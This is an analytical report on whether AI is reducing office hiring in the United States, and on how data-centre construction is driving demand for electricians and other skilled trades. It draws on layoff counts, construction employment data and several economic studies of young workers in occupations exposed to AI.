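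The monthly Challenger figures vary far more than any technology could explain. Those in the table were reported by Lichtenberg, Challenger, Gray & Christmas (*Challenger Report*, 2025), Blumenfeld (in *Challenger Report*, 2026) and the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9 percent |
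| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40 percent |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3 percent |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28 percent |

A few large companies can decide a month's total of job cuts attributed to AI, and an announcement may cover years of planned cuts. The total's fall between May and October and its rise in November therefore do not reflect similar changes in AI's ability to replace workers. In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Many product-supply jobs are in factories and distribution, so even cuts caused by automation may not be losses of office work. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology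 companies.

Such counts can overstate AI's effect because a chief executive can sound forward-looking by blaming AI instead of admitting to weak sales or careless hiring in 2021. Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI, for example by cutting a marketing team to buy computer chips. Those cuts are a consequence of the AI boom, but AI has not taken over the work. Challenger said in April 2026 that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, said that mass replacement of workers by AI was not visible in the labour data.

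The counts can also understate the effect, because they miss jobs that companies never advertise and leavers they don't replace. They also miss layoffs where AI played a part but the employer gave another reason, such as restructuring or economic conditions. Goldman's count is about 5,000 layoffs a month. In June 2026 the bank used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. That estimate depends on assumptions, but it can include hires that never happened.

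Layoffs have generally been low. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, Blumenfeld reports. Technology was an exception, with 178,450 cuts, up 16 percent and more than in any other industry. Across all industries, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, about a fifth of the total. Even if AI caused every layoff that employers have blamed on it since 2023, those layoffs would amount to less than a tenth of the 2.3 million office jobs that Axios finds missing. Most of that gap, whatever its cause, comes from companies hiring fewer people.

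## What is driving the present demand for skilled trades?

American construction firms employed 124,000 more people in October 2026 than a year earlier, even though housebuilding was shrinking. Data centres seem to account for most of the growth, and they are one reason contractors struggle to find electricians. Older tradespeople are also retiring, and immigration enforcement has taken some workers off building sites. Retirements will continue whatever happens to AI, but data-centre work depends on capital spending by a fairly small number of companies.

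### Housing against everything else

The table shows construction employment in thousands. The 2023 figures come from official data compiled by the Associated General Contractors of America, a builders' trade association, and the later ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The 2023 figure for non-residential trade contractors is the industry total minus the other four groups.

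| Type of firm | November 2023 | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade contractors, housing | 2,388 | 2,368 | 2,332 | −56 |
| Trade contractors, other buildings | 2,740 | 2,848 | 2,949 | +209 |
| Builders, housing | 927 | 925 | 921 | −6 |
| Builders, other buildings | 892 | 918 | 953 | +61 |
| Heavy and civil engineering | 1,138 | 1,184 | 1,213 | +75 |
| All construction | 8,085 | 8,243 | 8,367 | +282 |

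By November 2023 the Federal Reserve had stopped raising interest rates, and high mortgage rates were holding back housebuilding. Since then, employment at trade contractors has fallen by 2.3 percent in housing but risen by 7.6 percent in other building work. The same split appeared in 2006 and 2007, before both kinds of contractor started cutting jobs.

The monthly figures follow the same pattern. Construction lost 3,000 jobs in October 2026, but its non-residential side gained 13,300, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that total American employment fell by 6,000 in November, against a forecast gain of 90,000, while non-residential trade contractors added 8,800 jobs. An economist at the consultancy Capital Economics called employment linked to data centres a "bright spot".

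The steady growth in jobs at non-residential trade contractors over the previous year is better evidence of a boom than the contrast in November's figures. These contractors added 8,800 jobs in November, close to their average of 8,400 a month over the previous year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in total employment as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more, so a fall of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change.

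The boom is also uneven across the country. Only half of metropolitan areas added construction jobs in the year covered by the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Houston gained the most jobs and Atlanta lost the most, even though Atlanta is one of the country's larger data-centre markets. An electrician's prospects therefore also depend on local construction other than data centres.

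Weak housebuilding makes the shortage of electricians less severe. Residential trade contractors shed 36,000 jobs in the year to October, about a third of the number that non-residential trade contractors added. Some of those workers can move to non-residential work, although many house electricians would have to learn new skills to wire a data centre. If mortgage rates fell and housebuilding recovered, residential and non-residential contractors would compete for the same workers.

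### What Goldman's 319,000 measures

Economists at Goldman Sachs tried to isolate the effect of data centres. In December 2026 they estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction employment. These jobs are with electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and firms that build utilities and commercial buildings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*).

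The figure of 319,000 data-centre workers is an estimated gap between employment at the exposed firms and the trend in other construction, not a headcount. As a hypothetical example, if the exposed firms had 1,000,000 workers in 2022 and employment in other construction has since grown by 5 percent, the trend would put the exposed firms at 1,050,000. If they employ 1,250,000, the gap is 200,000. If employment in other construction then falls to 3 percent above its 2022 level, the gap grows to 220,000, even though employment at the exposed firms has not changed.

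Something like this may have happened in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) put the estimate at 216,000 in March, and the bank's report at the end of May put it at 212,000. It then rose by 107,000 in six months, or about 18,000 a month, which is faster than all non-residential construction was hiring over the year to October (about 14,000 a month). Part of the increase therefore probably reflects a weaker trend or revised data.

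The method also attributes to data centres the effect of anything else that helped the exposed firms more than other builders. For example, an electrical contractor that hired people to wire a hospital would also widen the gap. Contractor's *Construction Adds 28,000 Jobs in November as Nonresidential Work Leads Gains* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors attributed the industry's growth to specialty trades and to institutional projects, such as schools and hospitals.

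Comparing the construction estimate of 319,000 jobs with Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI doesn't show whether AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. The construction estimate is a net change in employment relative to a hypothetical level, and it starts a year earlier. The layoff count misses hires that never happened and doesn't account for whether the people laid off found other jobs. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how many office workers would be employed without AI, which is much harder to produce.

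Goldman's model estimated that AI caused a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month in the spring of 2026 and about 11,000 a month by June. Lichtenberg attributes most of that improvement to data-centre construction. If that is right, the June figure already includes some of the construction jobs, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

The construction jobs are also temporary. The American Edge Project, a technology-industry advocacy group, expects the data-centre boom to produce 4.7 million construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones. The larger number must include work spread over many years or in other industries, since American construction employs 8.4 million people in total. The ratio of about seven to one is more useful than either figure. Official data show little sign of permanent jobs so far. The data processing and web hosting industry category, which includes many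 of the companies that run data centres, lost about 26,000 jobs, or 5 percent, in the year to October.

### Power lines and factories

Data centres also create work in supplying their electricity. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, estimates that the United States will need roughly 500,000 additional workers by 2030 to meet demand for power from all sources, including homes and factories. Heavy and civil engineering, which includes power lines as well as roads and bridges, added 29,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, and utilities added about 10,000. These totals put a rough upper limit on recent job growth from power projects, although they exclude electrical contractors, who do some of the work.

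Factory building was an important driver earlier in the boom. Spending on it more than doubled between early 2022 and the middle of 2024, after Congress offered subsidies for semiconductor and battery plants. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) reports that factory spending was falling in October 2026 while spending on data centres rose. Electricians who were building chip plants in 2024 could therefore move to data centres without the total amount of work increasing.

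Existing factories have also been hiring. In October 2026, makers of electrical equipment employed 4.3 percent more people than a year earlier and makers of fabricated metal products 2.1 percent more, compared with 0.6 percent more in manufacturing as a whole. Some of this demand comes from the same boom, because data centres and power companies buy switchgear, steel frames and cooling equipment. It may benefit welders and machinists who don't work on building sites.

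*Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) quotes Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors, as saying that projects other than data centres are "being held back". In the same article, contractors blamed high costs and slow demand outside data centres. Data centres may contribute to these costs, since they compete with other projects for the same crews and equipment. If so, they have displaced some building work as well as adding to it.

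### Retirements and immigration

Most openings in the trades come from replacing people who leave, even when there is no boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings a year for electricians from 2024 to 2034. Roughly a tenth of those come from growth in the occupation. The rest come from replacing electricians who move to other work or stop working, so retirements account for only part of them. A contractor may therefore recruit constantly without growing.

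But retirement is slow and predictable. Although it can help explain why electricians were hard to find before 2022 and why they may be hard to find later, it can't explain why demand accelerated in one part of construction while it fell in another, since residential electricians age at the same rate as other electricians.

Immigration enforcement has had a more abrupt effect. The Associated General Contractors and NCCER, which trains construction workers, surveyed contractors in July and August 2026 and received 1,830 replies. Green (2026), in *The profession AI is hitting the hardest*, reports that 29 percent of the firms said enforcement had affected them in the previous six months. At 12 percent of firms, workers had left or not shown up because of actual or rumoured enforcement, and 16 percent said their subcontractors had lost workers. In the South, 42 percent of firms reported an effect.

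The survey counts affected firms, so it does not show how many workers left. Macrina Wilkins, the association's director of market insights, estimates that immigrants hold about a third of jobs in the construction trades. According to official figures, 7.8 million people work in construction and extraction occupations, so a third would be about 2.6 million. The industry would lose 26,000 workers if 1 percent of them stopped working, and 130,000 if 5 percent did. The larger loss would slightly exceed the number of jobs that construction as a whole gained in the year to October.

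Fewer immigrants and more data centres would both push up pay, but a loss of workers should reduce employment or slow its growth, while higher demand should increase it. Non-residential contractors have been adding workers quickly, so higher demand must be the stronger influence there. Employment in housing construction has fallen, and the loss of workers may be part of the reason, along with high mortgage rates.

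### Is there really a shortage?

An employer who can't find an electrician at the wage on offer may be offering too little. If the shortage is real, pay should rise faster than in other occupations, vacancies should stay open and existing staff should work longer hours.

Hourly pay in construction rose by 4.3 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Average pay across the private sector rose by 3.1 percent in the year to October. The gap of about one percentage point fits the dynamic shortage that Arrow and Capron described, in which pay keeps rising but lags behind demand. However, the gap is not large, and the construction figure covers all workers in the industry, including labourers and office staff.

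Older pay figures for particular trades give less support to the claim of a shortage. In the Bureau's annual survey of occupations, median pay rose by 3.5 percent for electricians and 4.8 percent for plumbers and pipefitters between May 2022 and May 2024, compared with 6.9 percent for all occupations. The survey excludes overtime pay, and a large intake of apprentices would pull the median down even if every qualified electrician got a rise. The figures also end before much of the recent growth in data-centre work. Still, electricians' pay up to 2024 gives little evidence of a severe national shortage.

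Vacancies are a stronger sign of demand, but they fluctuate. Construction firms had 259,000 open jobs at the end of October 2026, or 3 percent of all jobs in the industry, according to *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026). That was 32 percent more than a year earlier but 16.5 percent fewer than in September, which implies a fall of about 50,000 in one month.

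In the same month, 363,000 unemployed people had last worked in construction, or 1.4 for every vacancy. Construction's unemployment rate was 3.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for all workers, both without seasonal adjustment. (Trade publications often compare the unadjusted construction rate with the seasonally adjusted rate for all workers, 4.1 percent.) These figures do not suggest that construction as a whole lacks available workers.

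A shortage of particular skills is more plausible. Half of the firms in the contractors' survey said applicants lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licences, and Wilkins says electricians are the hardest to hire, followed by heating and cooling technicians, pipefitters and welders. An unemployed labourer cannot fill a job that requires a licence to install switchgear.

Low layoffs and high quits also suggest strong demand for construction workers. Construction layoffs in August 2026 were the lowest since 2000 (Phillips, 2026, *Construction layoffs hit lowest level since 2000*). Nearly 200,000 construction workers quit in September, the most in over three years (Phillips, 2026, *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September*), and people usually quit in large numbers when they expect to find something better. There is less evidence on hours, and it comes mainly from reports such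 as Hsu's of union electricians working lots of overtime.

In the survey's headline results, 87 percent of firms had openings for hourly craft workers, and 88 percent of those firms found the jobs "as hard or harder" to fill than a year earlier, which includes firms that saw no change. Only 28 percent of respondents had worked on a data-centre project. Of those, 58 percent said that such projects had increased competition for skilled workers, or about 16 percent of everyone surveyed. Contractors who never work on data centres may also have lost staff to them, but the figure does not measure that.

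Over time, higher pay increases the supply of electricians by bringing in apprentices and persuading older electricians to retire later. Wilkins argues that it cannot end the shortage because it only moves the same electricians between employers, but that is true only over the life of one project, since an apprenticeship takes years. Even in the short run, pay determines which projects go ahead, because customers who can't match a data centre's rates will wait.

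### Where the large shortage figures come from

Much larger numbers than 259,000 appear in news reports, and most of them come from organisations that want more people to train.

Fore attributes the claim that 2.1 million skilled-trades jobs could go unfilled by 2030 to a report by JLL, a property-services company, which it says cites the US Department of Education. In 2021 the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, which is linked to a manufacturers' association, forecast the same number of unfilled manufacturing jobs by 2030. If the claim comes from that forecast, it applies a manufacturing figure to the skilled trades, even though most manufacturing jobs are not in the skilled trades and most electricians do not work in manufacturing. In either case, the figure predates the data-centre boom or barely reflects it.

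Money Talks News' *There's Still a Heavy Demand for Workers. It's in Blue-Collar Jobs* (2026) reports another estimate, by the Alliance for America's Skilled Trades, that employers will need 1.7 million skilled-trades workers a year until 2035 and that training programmes may supply barely half of them. It lists Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, among the business leaders promoting the cause. Over nine years, 1.7 million a year adds up to about 15 million people, but only 12.3 million Americans now work in construction, extraction, installation, maintenance and repair combined. Most of the 1.7 million must therefore be replacements for people who leave, and the definition of a skilled trade must be broad.

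Forecasts like this subtract the expected number of trained workers from the expected number of openings. The difference is a shortage only if workers and employers don't adjust. In practice, some people learn on the job without completing a formal programme, others return to a trade they had left, and employers raise pay or manage with fewer workers. The forecast gap is a reasonable argument for training more people, but it does not predict how many jobs will be unfilled in 2035.

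Google's claim of "hundreds of thousands" of open roles, made in a blog post by Tim Chadwick, who runs its data-centre operations in Ohio and Indiana, is more modest. The number is believable, since construction alone has 259,000 openings and there are others in factories and maintenance. But any large industry always has many open jobs because filling them takes time, and Chadwick's examples include project managers as well as electricians and pipefitters.

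### Are office workers paying for the data centres?

The white-collar bust and the trades boom would be directly connected if companies were cutting office staff to pay for AI equipment. Andy Challenger suggested something similar when he said that AI was replacing the money for certain roles, if not the roles themselves. An executive who has promised investors a certain profit and then spends billions on data centres has to find savings, and payroll is one of the few large costs that can fall quickly.

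Layoffs can probably fund only a small part of the investment in AI hardware. That investment in the United States is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of economic output, Lichtenberg reports from Goldman's figures. If each of the 208,000 workers whose layoffs companies have blamed on AI had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the saving would be about $31 billion, less than 5 percent of the extra investment. Profits, borrowing and new shares must cover nearly all the rest.

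Companies save more by not hiring, but most of the missing office jobs are in professional and business services, where few firms build data centres. When an accountancy firm leaves a post empty, Microsoft gets none of the money saved unless the firm spends it on AI software.

Recent employment figures do not show a general squeeze on office payrolls. In the year to October 2026, as AI spending climbed, professional and business services added 269,000 jobs, although 74,000 of these were with temporary-staffing agencies. Information lost 119,000 jobs and financial activities lost 99,000. Together the three sectors grew by about 51,000 jobs, after shrinking on average since 2023. The losses in information are consistent with technology companies moving money from staff to equipment. But nearly half were in telecommunications, film and sound recording, and AI could have reduced the need for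 staff in the rest of the sector.

Better evidence would come from comparing companies. If companies are cutting office staff to pay for data centres, the firms that raised that spending most should have cut more office staff than similar firms that rent their computing power. The cuts should follow the spending decisions and be deeper at companies that cannot easily borrow. They should also reach departments where AI does little of the work, such as event planning or facilities management. If AI were replacing staff, the cuts would be concentrated in the jobs most exposed to it, and the company would get as much done as before. Until someone makes that comparison, the idea that data-centre spending is causing the cuts is plausible for a few large technology companies but poorly supported as an explanation for the wider fall in office hiring.

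Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres may also reduce labour demand indirectly, by pushing up the cost of credit and construction for everyone else. A retailer that postpones a new headquarters as a result needs fewer project managers and electricians. This effect would be very difficult to separate from that of the Federal Reserve's rate rises.

### How much of the boom depends on AI?

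Without the 319,000 jobs in Goldman's estimate, construction would have about 8.05 million workers, slightly fewer than in November 2023. If the estimate is right, AI investment accounts for all the industry's growth since then, but for less than 4 percent of its jobs.

That calculation probably overstates the dependence on data centres. Some of the electricians now building them would otherwise be working on projects that high costs have delayed, and Goldman's estimate includes some growth unrelated to AI. But housebuilding is shrinking and factory building has passed its peak, so nothing else is an obvious replacement on the same scale. Without data centres, construction employment would probably have been flat or grown slowly over the past three years, and the losses in housing would have been much more visible.

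Demand for electricians depends more on AI than demand for construction workers in general. If electricians held a quarter of the 319,000 jobs in Goldman's figure, which is only an assumption, that would be about 80,000 people, or roughly one in ten American electricians. Losing that much work quickly would turn a shortage of electricians into a surplus where data centres are concentrated. Employers would still have to replace the roughly 70,000 electricians who leave the occupation each year, so newcomers could find work without a boom, but with less choice of employer and less overtime.

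## Is AI reducing the hiring of office workers?

Payroll records show that employment has weakened for young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. Surveys show no matching jump in unemployment among graduates, and in Denmark, workplaces that encourage staff to use AI have cut young workers no faster than other workplaces. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different groups of people and outcomes.

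### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They follow the same firms throughout, so that firms joining or leaving ADP cannot create a false trend. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compare employment in each.

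Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 percent.

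This does not mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and some of the people behind that growth might otherwise have taken exposed jobs. The two most exposed fifths employed about 57 percent of the age group in November 2022, so the figures for a typical 100 young workers look like this:

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
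|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 |
| Other three fifths | 43 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 98 |

If 5 of the 57 had instead moved into less exposed jobs and nobody had lost work, the same calculation would still give a shortfall of 18 percent. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how far young people's employment has shifted away from exposed occupations. Their total employment fell by only 2 percent, but employment at all ages in the same firms grew by about 6 percent.

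Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Monthly updates from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show the same split by age within software development and customer service, two large exposed occupations. Among home health aides, who do work that AI mostly cannot, employment has grown fastest in the youngest group. The age split in exposed occupations remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations or technology firms, so the technology industry's troubles do not fully explain it.

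The records also do not show AI destroying jobs across the economy. Total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample, and people of that age in exposed occupations held about 4 percent. An 11 percent fall in the latter group's employment removes less than half of 1 percent of all jobs, which ordinary growth elsewhere can easily offset.

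### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

A group of workers can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. In the ADP records, workers of all ages have left their jobs at a lower rate since 2022. Among the young, the drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in jobs where AI can do little of the work, but hiring diverged between the two. If AI is responsible, it has so far displaced workers mainly by reducing hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

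A general hiring freeze could produce some of this pattern without AI, because it shrinks the youngest group in any occupation. It would affect exposed jobs more because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. But a similar gap appears in exposed jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18-to-21-year-olds, although the figures for that younger group are more erratic.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US Census Bureau data that match workers to employers to compare industries within each state by their exposure to AI. It found that, in the most exposed fifth, hires of 22-to-24-year-olds dropped soon after ChatGPT's release, and employment of this age group fell by 12 percent over the next ten quarters. The data are more representative than ADP's but less precise about what workers do, because a programmer and a receptionist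 at the same software company count as equally exposed.

The speed of the drop also weakens the case that AI caused it, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release. Some may have paused hiring to see what the technology could do, but causes already under way could also explain an immediate fall.

### Does the way people use AI matter?

If AI is replacing beginners, their employment should fall most where people hand whole tasks over to it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude into those that automate a task, as when a customer-service firm lets the model answer routine queries, and those in which the user and the model work together, as when an analyst asks it to criticise a draft.

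Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both automating and complementary uses of AI at the same time. In occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was 3.6 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment but was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

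This is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, since high interest rates would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use AI in them. But the occupations where people automate tasks may be those with standardised work, which companies can also send abroad or simplify with ordinary software. The scores also come from the customers of one AI company.

Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that have only begun to adopt it. This comparison has a similar weakness, because states with many early users of AI probably also have many technology companies, which had other reasons to hire fewer people after 2022.

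Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers.

Pay within a job can stay stable while people who fail to get that job earn less. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) estimated each college major's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates used to take. A major that once led mostly to programming would score high, whatever its graduates do now. In the version the Census Bureau released in September 2026, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates with the most exposed majors. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The shift away from exposed occupations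 in the payroll records may therefore be lowering young people's earnings, even if most of them are working.

### Reasons for caution

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. The most serious difficulty is that occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that harmed graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. The table shows how the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the comparison adjusts for other differences between occupations. These figures come from firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

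| Differences allowed for | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the estimate in the last row is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. In the larger group of firms covered since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

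If the pandemic left students with weaker skills, employers would have had a reason unrelated to AI to hire fewer graduates, and the smaller figures, which allow for education, would be closer to the truth. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the smaller figures would understate it.

The evidence on AI is mixed when occupations are split by education. Where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen in the least exposed, so a problem confined to graduates cannot be the whole explanation. Where more than 70 percent have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. This is evidence against blaming AI for the shortage of graduate jobs, but nearly all graduate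 occupations are at least moderately exposed, so there are few with low exposure to compare them with.

Some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, because office work survived lockdowns better. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and employment in the most exposed occupations has since fallen to about 17 points below its 2018–19 level relative to the least exposed. The end of a pandemic boom should not have pushed it below that level, but a lasting change that began during the pandemic could have.

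Remote work is one such change. Beginners are harder to train when they work from home, so companies with remote teams may prefer experienced staff. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that remote work is the more likely cause because junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The article also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find only a small role for remote work in the ADP records, using a measure from Lambert and Schindler. Lambert and Schindler found a much larger role using online professional profiles and job postings, and nobody has yet fully reconciled the two results.

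The last caution concerns the sample. ADP's clients include too many large firms and too many exposed jobs to represent the whole country. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, allows a check for 2022 to 2024. Over that period the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, where it could also have been zero. The two sources disagree mainly about certain sectors:

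| Gap for ages 22 to 25, 2022 to 2024 | ADP | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, which employ many office workers, the survey largely matches the ADP payroll records. In education, health and government it shows the opposite, with young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights respondents explain part of this difference. The ADP records therefore seem a reasonable guide to office-based industries, but they probably overstate the change for young Americans overall.

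In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that after they improved their data, the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. Those estimates matter because they compare exposed and unexposed jobs within the same company, which rules out the explanation that exposed workers chose worse employers.

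### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

Fairlie and Wu studied the summer of 2026 because they thought an effect was most likely to show then, but they found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 only with earlier summers. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where more remote work was available.

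Other studies of unemployment have similar findings. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic-policy institute, unemployment has been rising in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than in the least exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. But AI could also affect young people without degrees who would have worked in customer service or as clerks, so that conclusion is less certain than the figures.

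These results are compatible with a large shift in the payroll records. In the ADP sample, young people's total employment fell by about 2 percent. If the number of young people wanting work had stayed the same and everyone affected had kept looking, their unemployment rate would have risen by about two percentage points. It would have risen by less if some had returned to university. Those who took jobs in less exposed occupations would not have raised it at all, because a graduate who wanted to be a marketing assistant but works in a café counts as employed in both sets of data.

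Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out graduates who have never worked. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so it does not count these graduates as unemployed programmers, even if they are looking for programming work.

In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. It counts the tasks that AI could in theory speed up and that people use Claude for at work, giving more weight to automation. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, while Claude covered 33 percent.

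Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no observed exposure. The difference in unemployment between the two groups hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method could detect an increase of about one percentage point in that difference, so a modest decline in white-collar work could have gone undetected, although a collapse would have been obvious.

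They then used the same survey to count how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month, and found a different result. Starts in occupations with no exposure held steady at about 2 percent a month, while starts in the most exposed occupations fell by around half a percentage point. The fall averaged 14 percent relative to 2022 over the period since ChatGPT's release, and was barely statistically significant. People over 25 showed no such drop. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how the public sees its effects, but the survey is public and the finding resembles ADP's.

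Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also find a slowdown. In data from the same household survey and a government survey of vacancies and hiring, the rates at which workers find jobs and switch between them have fallen more for those with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, uses a much broader test, tracking how quickly the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing, on the theory that a major disruption would move many people between kinds of work. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the mix was not changing fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. This is good evidence against an upheaval, but young workers in exposed jobs are such a small share of the workforce that their losses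 would barely change these figures.

### What happens at firms that adopt AI?

If AI is the reason for weak hiring, the firms that use it should have cut back more than similar firms that do not.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They compared changes in earnings and hours after ChatGPT appeared, both between workers who did and did not use chatbots and between workplaces that did and did not encourage their use.

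Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, much as in the United States, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Hiring and separations also did not differ between the two groups of workplaces.

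One possible reason is that chatbot users spend the time they save on other tasks. In the survey, 85 percent said they did, and some took on new work such as checking the model's output. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff to use them, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Employers can save that much time without needing fewer workers if there is other useful work to do.

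For the period up to 2024, this is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the trouble young workers are having. If the same decline appears at firms that have not embraced the technology, something else may have caused it in both countries. There are three reasons not to extend the conclusion too far:

- The records end in December 2024, before companies began to use AI agents widely for whole pieces of work.
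- About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to encourage them, so the comparison is partly between heavier and lighter use.
- AI can reduce employment at firms that do not use it. If a retailer starts writing its own advertisements with a chatbot, the agency that used to write them may stop hiring copywriters.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job postings and found that fewer people were entering junior roles at firms that had adopted generative AI. They counted a firm as an adopter if its job advertisements asked for generative-AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements reveal the use of general tools like chatbots, which staff can adopt without the firm hiring a specialist.

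The two studies may be measuring different kinds of AI adoption. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably rebuilding part of its business around the technology, so it has more opportunity to do without junior staff than a firm that only gives its accountants a chatbot. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic.

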